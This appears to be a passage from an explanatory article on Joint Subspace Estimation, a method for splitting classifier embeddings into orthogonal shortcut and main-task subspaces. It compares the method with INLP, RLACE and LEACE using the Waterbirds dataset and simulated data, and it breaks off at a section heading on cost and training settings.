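# Splitting a neural embedding into orthogonal spurious-concept and main-task subspaces with statistical tests

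## What does it mean to split an embedding into a shortcut part and a task part?

An image classifier is a neural network trained on photographs that people have labelled, so that it can sort photographs into categories. Training pushes the network to use whatever predicts the labels, including features linked to them only by accident. If nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, the network can learn to rely on the grass, and it will then do badly on a cow in the snow. Such an accidental link is called a spurious correlation, and the grass is called a spurious feature, or shortcut.

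The network turns the photograph into a list of numbers, called the embedding, before it gives an answer. The embedding often carries both the shortcut and the feature that should decide the answer. Splitting it means finding which directions in the embedding space represent the shortcut and which represent the task, so that one can delete the shortcut directions and keep the task directions.

### Birds on the wrong background

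The standard test case is the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, so the background alone almost always gives the right answer. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the background doesn't help.

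Every image therefore has two labels. The main-task label, y_mt, is the one the classifier should predict: 1 for a waterbird, 0 for a landbird. The spurious label, y_sp, is 1 for a water background and 0 for land. Two binary labels make four groups, and Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, give the number of training images in each:

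| | Land background (y_sp = 0) | Water background (y_sp = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird (y_mt = 0) | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird (y_mt = 1) | 56 | 1,057 |

The label agreement rate is the share of images whose two labels match. Here it is (3,498 + 1,057) / 4,795 = 0.95. A rate of 0.5 means no spurious correlation.

A classifier that used only the background would have an overall accuracy of 95% on images like the training ones, but it would misclassify every landbird on water and every waterbird on land. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four groups. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 (a widely used image network with 50 layers) in the ordinary way, it reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. Roder and Schweighofer got 93.6% and 74.9% from the same architecture in 2026. The two averages are not quite comparable,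 since the earlier one weights the groups by their training frequency.

Newer and larger models have the same weakness. Roder and Schweighofer also prompted Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both images and text, to ignore the background, and it scored 86.5% overall and 70.6% on the worst group. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) trained a simple classifier on embeddings from SigLIP 2, a recent image-and-text model, and got 83.6% overall and 67.4% on the worst group. When they left out all the mismatched training images, worst-group accuracy fell to 21.9%.

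Hard groups could be hard for some other reason, such as birds that are difficult to make out against a forest. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that mostly rules this out. It rebuilt Waterbirds at several agreement rates, kept the training set at 4,775 images, and always tested at a rate of 0.5. With ordinary training, raising the agreement rate from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered average accuracy by three points, from 89.7% to 86.7%, and worst-group accuracy by fifteen, from 87.3% to 72.4%. At 0.9, accuracy was 98.4% and 92.0% in the two groups whose labels match, compared with 77.5% and 72.9% in the two whose labels differ.

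### From an embedding to a concept direction

The last layer of a ResNet-50 before classification produces 2,048 numbers per image. Write z for this vector and d for its length. What remains after that layer is a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Logistic regression is the version that outputs a probability:

p(y = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

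Here w is the vector of weights, w·z is the sum of the products, and b is an offset. A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a total of 3 gives about 95%.

Training chooses w and b to make the cross-entropy small. For one example, cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label. It is 0.105 when that probability is 0.9, 0.693 when it is 0.5, and 2.303 when it is 0.1, so confident mistakes increase it the most.

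The weights w form a vector in the same space as z, and the prediction depends only on how far z lies along it. Dividing w by its length gives the unit vector v = w/‖w‖. If the classifier predicts the background, v is a concept direction for "background". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced this idea as a "concept activation vector", the direction perpendicular to the boundary between examples with the concept and those without it.

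Finding such a direction is easy. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), where the embeddings had far more dimensions than there were examples, logistic regression separated the training examples perfectly for all 148 concepts tested. A direction that separates the training data may therefore represent something other than the intended concept.

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that linear classifiers also favour directions in which the embeddings vary a lot. Training usually penalises large weights, and a small weight is enough to separate two classes along a high-variance direction, whereas a low-variance direction needs a large one. If the data are rescaled so that every direction varies equally, the penalty becomes the sum of u_k²/λ_k, where u_k is the weight on direction k and λ_k is that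 direction's original variance, so high-variance directions are penalised less. Whether this favours the shortcut depends on where the shortcut lies, and the paper relies on earlier work suggesting that shortcuts tend to be simple, high-variance features. A background that fills most of the picture is a plausible example.

### Deleting a direction

One direction may not be enough to capture a concept like "background". A subspace is the set of all vectors formed by combining a few directions; in three dimensions, two directions span a plane through the origin. The spurious subspace is the set of directions in the embedding that determine y_sp, and the main-task subspace is the set of directions that determine y_mt. Two directions are orthogonal if they are perpendicular, which means that their dot product v₁·v₂ is zero. Two subspaces are orthogonal if every direction in one is perpendicular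 to every direction in the other.

Orthogonal projection deletes a subspace. For a single direction v of length 1, it replaces z with z − (v·z)v: measure how much of z lies along v, and subtract exactly that much. For several directions, choose them perpendicular to one another, each of length 1, and make them the columns of a matrix V. The operation is then

z → (I − VVᵀ)z

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. The directions in V go to zero and form the kernel of the projection. The output always lies in the directions perpendicular to them, which form its range.

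In an embedding with only two numbers, the first for the background and the second for the bird, a waterbird on water might have z = (3, 2). If v = (1, 0), then v·z = 3, and subtracting 3v from z gives (0, 2). This sets the background number to zero and leaves the bird number unchanged. A waterbird on land at (−3, 2) also ends up at (0, 2), so later steps can't distinguish the two backgrounds.

Suppose the estimate of the background direction is somewhat off, say v = (0.8, 0.6). Then v·z = 2.4 + 1.2 = 3.6, and the result is (3 − 2.88, 2 − 2.16) = (0.12, −0.16). The bird number drops from 2 to just below zero, on the landbird side. We should expect this kind of tilt when the labels are correlated, because the bird then helps to predict the background.

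A linear classifier trained after the projection cannot use the deleted directions, whatever weights w it learns. Its score, w·(I − VVᵀ)z, equals ((I − VVᵀ)w)·z, which is the score the original embedding z would give if w had no component in V. Moving z along a deleted direction therefore leaves the score unchanged.

Zaazou and Thomas tested whether real embeddings split into an object part and a background part. They pasted objects onto random backgrounds 300,000 times and compared each composite's embedding with the sum of the object's embedding and the background's, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. SigLIP 2 averaged 0.91 and CLIP, an older image-and-text model, 0.82. Networks of the same design trained on labelled images from the ImageNet collection got 0.72 to 0.75. However, an encoder that ignored the background and always returned the object's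 vector would still score 0.71 if the object and background vectors were perpendicular, and more if they were similar. A score of 0.91 is therefore suggestive evidence of a split, while 0.72 is close to no evidence. Even if an embedding is a sum of two parts, those parts need not be perpendicular, so orthogonality remains a separate assumption.

### Toy data with a known answer

Nobody knows the true background directions of a real ResNet-50, which makes it hard to check whether a method has found them. For this reason the 2024 paper by Holstege and colleagues also uses artificial embeddings. Each one consists of 20 normally distributed numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The first, z₁, is the spurious feature and the second, z₂, is the main-task feature. These two have correlation ρ, and the other 18 are independent noise. Each label is then a random draw that depends on its own coordinate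 alone:

p(y_sp = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−3z₁)

p(y_mt = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−3z₂)

The slope of 3 sets how sharply the label follows the coordinate. The main-task label is 1 with probability 95% at z₂ = 1 and 65% at z₂ = 0.2. Because of this randomness, even a classifier that used z₂ perfectly would be right only about 84% of the time. The two labels are also less correlated than the two coordinates. At ρ = 0.9, the labels agree in roughly 74% of examples, so ρ is not the rate at which the labels agree.

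The correct split is known here, with the first axis as the spurious subspace and the second as the main-task subspace. These axes are perpendicular at every value of ρ, since correlation in the data doesn't change the angle between them. In Waterbirds, for example, the directions for "background" and "bird" could be perpendicular even though the training images nearly always pair water with waterbirds.

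A typical dataset has 2,000 examples, 80% for training and 20% for validation, plus a test set of the same size in which ρ is 0. Ordinary logistic regression trained at ρ = 0 gets 83.7% accuracy on average and 81.9% on the worst group, about as good as the noise allows. Trained at ρ = 0.9, it gets 79.4% and 68.4%. Accuracy drops because z₁ and z₂ are nearly interchangeable at ρ = 0.9 in a sample of this size, so the regression puts some weight on z₁ even though y_mt depends only on z₂. With unlimited data, it would give z₁ no weight.

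### Reasons to split after training

Splitting an embedding leaves the trained network frozen and only requires a new linear classifier on top, whereas removing a concept from raw images or text is difficult and costly. The approach assumes the network learned about birds, since no projection can restore a feature that the embedding lacks. Holstege and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which networks trained on spuriously correlated data had learned both the spurious and the task features.

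The most direct reason to split an embedding is to control what a model uses. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) lists systematic bias, harm to patients and compromised safety among the consequences of leaving shortcuts in place. When the unwanted concept is a sensitive attribute such as gender, people may want to remove it from the embedding even if it predicts well.

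A split can also help test whether a model relies on the shortcut. If deleting the background directions changes the predictions a lot, this suggests that the model was relying on the background. But if the deletion also removed some bird information, that loss could have caused the change instead.

The split can also be judged by its accuracy when the correlation breaks, as it does in the Waterbirds test set. Other methods do well on this measure. In Roder and Schweighofer's experiments, retraining only the last layer on data with equal-sized groups raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 90.7%, without identifying any subspace. Holstege and colleagues put interpretability first and treat accuracy on the balanced test set largely as a proxy. If a classifier still recognises birds on unfamiliar backgrounds after the shortcut part is deleted, that is a sign that the deletion removed the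 shortcut without removing the task features.

Joint Subspace Estimation (JSE) estimates the shortcut (spurious-concept) and main-task subspaces together, requiring them to be orthogonal. It then applies statistical tests to the cross-entropy of predictions made from each candidate direction to classify that direction as part of the shortcut, the task or neither.

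## Why does removing only the shortcut also damage the task?

Before JSE, methods for removing a concept from an embedding typically used only the label of that concept. To remove the background from Waterbirds embeddings, they used labels for which images showed water, but not for which showed waterbirds. When the two labels are correlated, information about the bird also helps to predict the background, so these methods remove some of it too.

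### Three ways to erase a concept

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict y_sp from the embeddings, and take its concept direction v.
2. Project v out of every embedding.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected embeddings. If it predicts y_sp better than always guessing the more common label, go back to step 2 with its direction. Otherwise stop.

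Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so n rounds delete n dimensions. Several rounds are usually necessary because a concept can be spread across many directions. Ravfogel and colleagues tried to remove gender from GloVe vectors, which are embeddings of single words. A linear classifier could tell male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy before removal and 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%, but the last layer of an image classifier is linear, so linear removal is enough there.

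Relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (RLACE) looks for the whole projection at once. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes it as a game between a linear predictor trained to recover the concept and a limited-rank projection trained to prevent this.

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) replaces the training with a formula. *LEACE* (2023), the paper that introduced it, gives an exact condition for linear guardedness, the state in which no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess. The condition is that the covariance between the embedding and the concept label is zero. For a binary label,

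Cov(z, y_sp) = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

where p is the share of examples with y_sp = 1, and m₁ and m₀ are the mean embeddings of the two classes. Zero covariance therefore means that images with water and images with land have the same mean embedding.

If the two classes have equal means, no linear classifier can have a lower expected cross-entropy loss than a constant guess. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the classifier's score, so replacing each example's score with the average score of its class cannot raise the expected loss. When the class means are equal, the two average scores are also equal, so this replacement turns any linear classifier into a constant guess. The paper also proves the converse, that the class means must be equal if no linear classifier can beat a constant guess.

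Write c for the vector Cov(z, y_sp). A linear map P changes the covariance to Pc, so P achieves linear guardedness exactly when c is in its kernel. Many maps satisfy this, and LEACE picks the one that moves the embeddings least in mean squared distance. It first whitens the data, which means transforming them so that all directions have equal variance and no two are correlated. It then deletes one direction by orthogonal projection and undoes the whitening. For embeddings with mean zero and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the three operations reduce to

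z → z − [(cᵀΣ⁻¹z) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c)] c

This subtracts a multiple of c, but usually not the multiple that an orthogonal projection would subtract.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested a simpler method, which uses one orthogonal projection to remove the difference between the two class means. It hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less. Changes in nearest neighbours measure general damage to the embedding, though, which may not match the damage to a particular task.

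### What zero covariance does to the toy data

In the toy data, z₁ is the spurious feature, z₂ is the main-task feature, and ρ is their correlation. The correct direction to delete is the first axis, (1, 0).

We can write z₂ = ρz₁ + e, where e is independent of z₁. Since y_sp depends only on z₁, e has zero covariance with y_sp, so Cov(z₂, y_sp) = ρ·Cov(z₁, y_sp). The 18 noise coordinates also have zero covariance with y_sp. The vector c therefore points along (1, ρ) rather than (1, 0). At ρ = 0.8, for example, the mean of (z₁, z₂) is about (0.69, 0.55) when y_sp = 1 and (−0.69, −0.55) when y_sp = 0. More data won't correct the direction of c, because the true covariance also points along (1, ρ).

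Putting c into the LEACE formula gives a simple result, because Σ⁻¹c points along the first axis:

(z₁, z₂) → (0, z₂ − ρz₁)

The first coordinate becomes zero, as intended, but the second now contains the spurious feature through the term −ρz₁. In the training data, this term exactly cancels the part of z₂ that predicts y_sp. In test data without the correlation, there is nothing to cancel, so the term only adds error.

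Any projection P that removes c has the same problem as LEACE. A classifier with weights w, trained after P, has effective weights u = Pᵀw on the original embedding. If Pc = 0, then u·c = 0, which here means u₁ + ρu₂ = 0. Apart from the noise coordinates, the score must therefore be a multiple of z₂ − ρz₁. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves the general result that if two projections have the same kernel, classifiers retrained after them without regularisation make identical predictions. This covers both SPLINCE, the projection the paper proposes, and the deletion of the mean difference.

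We can now calculate the accuracy that a LEACE classifier reaches on test data where z₁ and z₂ are independent, assuming unlimited training data. The classifier predicts a waterbird, so to speak, when z₂ > ρz₁. For an example with z₂ = t, this happens with probability Φ(t/ρ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The true label is 1 with probability σ(3t), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The prediction is correct if both are 1 or both are 0, so

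accuracy = ∫ φ(t) [σ(3t)Φ(t/ρ) + (1 − σ(3t))(1 − Φ(t/ρ))] dt

where φ is the standard normal density. Numerical integration gives 78.2% at ρ = 0.5 and 73.6% at ρ = 0.8. The ceiling set by the randomness of the labels is 83.6%.

Holstege and colleagues ran these methods on simulated datasets of 2,000 examples, 100 times for each value of ρ. Average accuracy on uncorrelated test data, in percent, was:

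| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE, by integration | 83.6 | 78.2 | 73.6 |
| LEACE, simulated | 83.8 | 78.4 | 73.8 |
| RLACE, simulated | 83.6 | 79.5 | 74.5 |
| INLP, simulated | 83.7 | 61.6 | 55.9 |
| No removal, simulated | 83.7 | 83.4 | 81.9 |

The LEACE simulations agree with the integral to within 0.2 points, so the tilt of c explains essentially all of the loss. RLACE's results are close to LEACE's, as the theory predicts, because RLACE always removed a single direction in these experiments, and c is the only single direction whose removal gives linear guardedness. RLACE's slightly higher accuracy may come from its stopping rule, which ended training once the concept classifier's accuracy fell below 51% and so left a small part of the concept in the embedding.

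All three methods did worse than no removal. Ordinary logistic regression puts some weight on z₁, but requiring zero covariance forces a weight of −ρ on z₁ for every unit of weight on z₂.

### Why examples with matching labels suffer most

At ρ = 0.8, LEACE classified 55.4% and 55.9% of examples correctly in the two groups whose labels match, but 91.7% and 92.1% in the two groups whose labels differ. Ordinary training showed the opposite pattern, with 86.0% in both matched groups and 77.8% in both mismatched groups.

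The reversal occurs because z₁ has a negative coefficient in the score, z₂ − 0.8z₁. When both labels are 1, z₁ and z₂ both average about 0.69, so the average score is 0.69 − 0.55 = 0.14, barely above the threshold of zero. When y_mt is 1 and y_sp is 0, z₁ averages −0.69 and the average score is 0.69 + 0.55 = 1.24. For birds, this means the classifier has learned to count a water background as evidence against a waterbird, so it does worse on waterbirds on water and better on waterbirds on land.

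In the limiting case ρ = 1, the score would be z₂ − z₁. If both labels are 1, the two coordinates have the same distribution in the test data, so each is equally likely to be the larger, and accuracy in the matching groups would be exactly 50%. In the simulations at ρ = 0.9, accuracy in these groups had already fallen to 52.6% and 53.0%.

Matching examples are also more common wherever the correlation still holds. Repeating the integration for test data with ρ = 0.8, the same as in training, gives an accuracy of about 67%, lower than the 73.6% on uncorrelated data. Someone who applied LEACE here as a precaution would therefore lose the most accuracy if the correlation persisted in the test data.

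### INLP finds the right direction and then continues

INLP starts better than LEACE. Its first step is a logistic regression of y_sp on all 20 coordinates, and y_sp follows a logistic model that depends on z₁ alone. With a large sample, the weights therefore approach (3, 0, …, 0), and v approaches the first axis. Unlike the covariance, the regression weights reflect that z₂ adds nothing once z₁ is known. If INLP stopped after this projection, it would delete only the spurious subspace.

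INLP doesn't stop after the first projection, because z₂ still predicts y_sp. Examples with a high z₂ tended to have a high z₁ before the projection, and their labels have not changed. At ρ = 0.8, guessing y_sp from the sign of z₂ is right about 74% of the time, by an integral like the one above. INLP stops only when a classifier can't predict y_sp better than a constant guess, which is right 50% of the time. So it trains a second classifier, finds the second axis, and deletes the main-task feature.

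Only noise remains, on which a classifier would get 50%. The simulated 55.9% is a little higher, probably because directions estimated from 2,000 examples are inexact and leave some of z₂ behind. Holstege and colleagues show one such run at ρ = 0.8, in which each of the two deleted directions mixes the spurious and main-task features. Deleting both directions still removes nearly all of both features.

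The damage begins at modest correlations. INLP's average accuracy was 79.8% at ρ = 0.2 and 66.5% at ρ = 0.4, where ordinary training still reached 83.4%. At ρ = 0.1, INLP lost almost nothing (83.4%), presumably because the link between z₂ and y_sp was too weak to detect in most runs. A larger sample makes that link easier to detect and so lowers INLP's accuracy.

Ravfogel and colleagues did use the main-task label in one refinement. In each round, they trained the concept classifier on examples from a single, randomly chosen main-task class, such as nurses. They wanted to remove gender within each profession as well as overall, because gender can remain predictable among nurses even when it is not predictable across the whole dataset. The refinement also weakens the link between concept and task, but it would not protect z₂ in the toy data. Even among examples with y_mt = 1, higher values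 of z₂ still go with higher values of z₁.

The difficulty comes from the goal of making y_sp unpredictable. An ideal embedding would contain no trace of the background, so its mean would be a for waterbirds and b for landbirds, whatever the background. If waterbirds make up a share π₁ of the images with water and π₀ of the images with land, the mean embeddings for the two backgrounds differ by (π₁ − π₀)(a − b). In the Waterbirds training set the shares are 85% and 2%, so the difference is zero only if a = b, and in that case no linear classifier can recognise the birds. The ideal embedding therefore fails the test of linear guardedness, and INLP would keep deleting from it.

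In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that when the two binary labels are associated, an embedding that is linearly guarded overall must either lose all linear task signal or leave the concept linearly detectable within at least one main-task class. They then applied LEACE to embeddings of celebrity photographs from four vision models, using 85 pairs of attributes. The concept remained detectable within task classes for all four models. A formula based on statistics from before the erasure also tracked how much task performance each pair lost.

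### Concept classifiers that use task features

INLP's first direction is correct in the toy data if the sample is large enough, but on real embeddings even that direction can be wrong. Yonatan Belinkov made part of this argument in *Probing Classifiers* (2022), an article on training a classifier on an embedding to find out what the embedding contains. Later authors cite it for the argument that a concept classifier trained in the usual way will use any feature that improves its accuracy, including features merely correlated with the concept.

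Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove the stronger result that the classifier can use task features even when they don't improve accuracy. They assume that the embedding has separate coordinates for concept and task, and that the concept coordinates alone classify every training example correctly. Their proof is for the max-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Logistic regression approaches this classifier if the classes are separable and training continues long enough.

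A four-image example shows how removing the background can also remove information about the bird. The first coordinate represents the background and the second the bird, with a waterbird on water at (1, 1), a landbird on land at (−1, −1), a landbird on water at (3, −1) and a waterbird on land at (−3, 1). The first coordinate separates water from land, but the nearest images are only 1 away from the boundary. The direction (0.71, 0.71) also separates them, with all four images 1.41 away. The max-margin classifier for the background therefore gives equal weight to the background and bird coordinates. If INLP projects this direction out, the two images whose bird matches the background both move to (0, 0), so the waterbird and landbird become indistinguishable. The mismatched images move to (2, −2) and (−2, 2), so their background and bird coordinates are now the same number with opposite signs.

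The lemma requires that the task features agree with the concept label on the examples nearest the clean boundary, which here are the matching images. A strong correlation makes this likely, since most examples then match.

Kumar and colleagues also tested INLP on text. They trained "clean" task classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so the classifiers had no reason to use it and removing it should not affect their accuracy. In one task, the classifier decided whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words. After enough rounds of INLP, the clean classifier fell to random guessing at every label agreement rate they tried except 0.5. On two Twitter datasets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%. On artificial sentences it fell to 50% at every rate, and it fell faster when the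 rate was higher.

Stopping the removal early to protect the task can leave a classifier that relies on the concept more than before, because of the mixing shown in the four-image example. In the artificial sentences, the task was to detect number words and the concept was sentence length. At an agreement rate of 0.8, by the time task accuracy began to drop, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25%, more than for the clean classifier.

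In these experiments, INLP lowered task accuracy even in classifiers that did not use the concept, so a drop in accuracy after erasure does not prove that a model relied on the concept.

Kumar and colleagues found related problems with adversarial training, in which the network learns the task while a concept classifier is trained to predict the concept from the network's embedding. On the contradiction task, the concept classifier's accuracy fell only to about the label agreement rate, not to 50%. They point out that this would happen even with perfect removal, because the task features alone predict the concept that well. A concept classifier's accuracy therefore can't show whether the remaining signal comes from the shortcut or from the task.

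### Comparing the two labels

The main-task label can help tell these cases apart. In the toy data at ρ = 0.8, z₁ predicts y_sp with 84% accuracy and y_mt with 74%. The figures are reversed for z₂. Both directions pass INLP's test, but only z₁ predicts the spurious label better than the main-task label.

Holstege and colleagues therefore add a second criterion. A direction belongs to the spurious subspace only if it predicts y_sp better than a constant guess and predicts y_sp better than it predicts y_mt. JSE checks both with statistical tests. With the second criterion, the procedure would delete z₁ and keep z₂, even though z₂ predicts the background.

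This criterion can only accept or reject a direction that a classifier has already found. In the four-image example, the classifier's direction (0.71, 0.71) separates the backgrounds perfectly and does no better than chance on the birds, so it would pass both criteria, yet deleting it would still damage the bird task. The method therefore also has to use the main-task label when estimating the direction. In the example, the max-margin classifier for the birds uses only the second coordinate, and the direction perpendicular to it is exactly the background direction.

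## How are the two sets of directions estimated together?

JSE trains a background classifier and a bird classifier at the same time and requires their weight vectors to be perpendicular. It repeats this fit inside two nested loops, which collect directions of each kind until the next candidate fails the statistical tests.

### The joint objective

Let w_sp and b_sp be the weights and offset of the classifier for y_sp, and w_mt and b_mt those of the classifier for y_mt. Holstege and colleagues choose all four to minimise

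Σᵢ [L(ŷ_sp,i, y_sp,i) + L(ŷ_mt,i, y_mt,i)], subject to w_sp·w_mt = 0

where L is the cross-entropy, ŷ is a predicted probability, and the sum runs over the training examples.

They solve this by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss. Plain gradient descent has no way to enforce a constraint, so they build it into the formula for the second prediction:

ŷ_sp = σ(w_sp·z + b_sp)

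ŷ_mt = σ(((I − P)w_mt)·z + b_mt), with P = w_sp w_spᵀ / ‖w_sp‖²

The matrix I − P removes the component of a vector along w_sp, so (I − P)w_mt is perpendicular to w_sp whatever values the weights take. Scaling (I − P)w_mt to unit length gives the main-task direction v_mt, and scaling w_sp the same way gives the spurious direction v_sp.

The formula changes only w_mt, but it doesn't prioritize the spurious classifier. Every perpendicular pair is still possible, because the projection leaves w_mt unchanged if it is already perpendicular to w_sp. Both losses also influence w_sp, since it appears in both predictions.

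We can see what the constraint achieves in the earlier example with images at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (3, −1) and (−3, 1). A max-margin classifier trained only on the background chose the direction (0.71, 0.71), which mixes background and bird. Suppose instead that two perpendicular classifiers must each give every image a score of at least 1 on the correct side, with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. If the background direction is tilted by an angle θ from the first axis towards the second, this sum is

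1/(1 + sin 2θ) + 1/(1 − sin 2θ) = 2/cos² 2θ

for θ between 0° and 45°. The first term belongs to the background classifier and shrinks as θ grows, which is why that classifier alone ends up at 45°. The second belongs to the bird classifier and grows faster than the first shrinks. Tilting the other way increases both terms. The minimum is therefore at θ = 0, where the background direction is exactly (1, 0).

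In the toy data, the constraint also reduces estimation error. With unlimited data, separate logistic regressions would give perpendicular weights, (3, 0, …) for y_sp and (0, 3, 0, …) for y_mt. In a finite sample, each estimate tilts towards the other feature. At ρ = 0.8 with 1,600 training examples, the large-sample formula for logistic regression gives this tilt a standard error of about 2.3°. The constraint forces both directions to tilt by the same angle, so both sets of labels help to estimate it, which halves the variance and lowers the standard error to about 1.7°.

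Each logistic regression on its own is a convex problem, so gradient descent can reliably find its best solution. The orthogonality constraint makes the joint problem non-convex, so gradient descent is no longer guaranteed to find the best solution.

### Why the two losses count equally

Holstege and colleagues give the two losses equal weight so that the fit does not favour one label over the other. This matters when the same direction best predicts both labels, because the constraint allows only one classifier to use it.

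This happens in the toy data once z₂ is removed. At ρ = 0.8, the remaining feature z₁ predicts both labels. Using it lowers the average cross-entropy from 0.69 to 0.36 for y_sp and from 0.69 to 0.51 for y_mt (computed by numerical integration). The reduction is larger for y_sp (0.33 versus 0.18), so with equal weights the best fit assigns z₁ to the spurious classifier.

If the main-task loss counted more than about 1.9 times as much, the best fit would assign z₁ to the main-task classifier. The tests would then reject z₁ as a main-task direction, because it predicts y_sp better. The spurious candidate would be a noise direction and would also fail the tests, so JSE would stop without deleting anything.

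Equal weights work less well if one label is much easier to predict than the other. Suppose the slope in the toy data were 6 for y_sp and 2 for y_mt. At ρ = 0.9, the main-task feature z₂ would predict y_sp better than it predicts y_mt, so the fit would assign z₂ to the spurious classifier once z₁ had been removed. Holstege and colleagues keep the weights equal in this case and adjust the tests instead.

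### Two nested loops

One perpendicular pair is usually not enough, because information about the bird can occupy several directions. For example, an embedding might have three numbers, for background, bird shape and bird colour. If the first main-task direction is (0, 0.8, 0.6), a mixture of shape and colour, the spurious direction could be (0.9, 0.26, −0.35). This is perpendicular to the main-task direction but still contains shape and colour, so deleting it would remove some information about the bird.

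JSE therefore removes the first main-task direction from a working copy of the embeddings and fits a new pair. If (0, 0.6, −0.8) still helps predict the bird, JSE can find it in the second fit and remove it too. The only direction perpendicular to both main-task directions is then (1, 0, 0), which encodes only the background.

In the full procedure below, Z is the matrix of training embeddings, with one row per example and d columns:

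```
Z_clean = Z
for i = 1, 2, ..., d:
    Z_work = Z_clean
    for j = 1, 2, ..., d:
        fit the joint objective on Z_work to get v_sp[i] and v_mt[j]
        if v_mt[j] passes the main-task tests:
            Z_work = Z_clean with v_mt[1], ..., v_mt[j] projected out
        else:
            leave the inner loop
    if v_sp[i] passes the spurious tests:
        Z_clean = Z with v_sp[1], ..., v_sp[i] projected out
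        save v_mt[1], ..., v_mt[j-1] as the main-task basis
    else:
        leave the outer loop
return v_sp[1], ..., v_sp[i-1] and the saved main-task basis
```

The inner loop removes main-task directions only from Z_work. Each outer pass starts with the line "Z_work = Z_clean", which restores them, and JSE then estimates them again with one more background direction removed.

Each round of the inner loop also replaces the spurious candidate v_sp[i]. JSE tests only the last version, estimated after removing every main-task direction that passed. That version is perpendicular to those directions and to the spurious directions accepted earlier, so the two subspaces JSE returns are orthogonal.

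This depends on how the weights are initialized. Once a direction is removed from the embeddings, a weight along it has no effect on the predictions, so gradient descent does not shrink it. Random initial weights can therefore leave a component along the removed direction in the new estimate. An implementation should start the weights without this component or subtract it afterwards.

If the first spurious candidate fails, the published procedure returns no main-task basis either, because it saves that basis only after accepting a spurious direction.

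### The toy data, step by step

With ρ = 0.8 and reasonably accurate estimates, JSE fits the joint objective four times:

| Fit | Features left | Spurious candidate | Main-task candidate | What JSE does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass 1, round 1 | z₁, z₂ | z₁ | z₂ | Accepts z₂ and removes it from the working copy |
| Pass 1, round 2 | z₁ | z₁ | noise | Rejects the noise direction, accepts z₁ as spurious, deletes it and restores z₂ |
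| Pass 2, round 1 | z₂ | noise | z₂ | Accepts z₂ again and removes it from the working copy |
| Pass 2, round 2 | none | noise | noise | Rejects both and stops |

In the first fit, the spurious classifier uses z₁ and the main-task classifier uses z₂. The main-task candidate z₂ passes because it predicts y_mt better than y_sp. In the second fit, z₁ is the only informative feature left. With equal weighting, the spurious classifier uses z₁, which leaves the main-task classifier only the 18 noise coordinates. The main-task candidate then predicts y_mt no better than a constant guess, so the inner loop ends. The spurious candidate z₁ then passes its tests because it predicts y_sp better than y_mt.

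The second pass starts with z₂ and the noise. INLP would delete z₂ at this point because it still predicts y_sp. In JSE, z₂ reduces the loss on y_mt more than the loss on y_sp, so the fit assigns it to the main-task classifier. After JSE removes z₂ from the working copy, only noise is left, and no spurious candidate can pass the tests. JSE returns z₁ as the only spurious direction and z₂ as the only main-task direction.

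Holstege and colleagues show one simulated run, at ρ = 0.8 with 2,000 examples, in which JSE likewise found a single spurious vector and assigned the remaining separation between the classes to the main task.

### The remaining directions and the final classifier

JSE leaves some directions out of both subspaces. The final embedding is (I − V_sp V_spᵀ)z, where the columns of V_sp are the accepted spurious directions, so it keeps everything orthogonal to them. In the toy data, that includes z₂ and the 18 noise coordinates.

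A direction also stays in the embedding if it predicts both labels about equally well, because a candidate must predict one label better than the other. This protects the task but can leave part of the shortcut in the embedding. Each loop also ends at its first rejected candidate, so if the next spurious candidate were ambiguous in this way, JSE would stop there even if a weaker but purely spurious direction remained.

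Finally, JSE trains a new logistic regression for y_mt on the projected embeddings. The network's original last layer is unsuitable because it was trained with the background available. JSE uses the weights w_mt from the joint fits only to find directions.

In the toy data at ρ = 0.8, this final classifier averaged 83.3% accuracy on uncorrelated test data over 100 runs, close to the ceiling of 83.6%. Its accuracy was between 83.1% and 83.7% in all four groups, whereas LEACE's accuracy differed widely between matching and mismatched groups.

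### Cost and training settings

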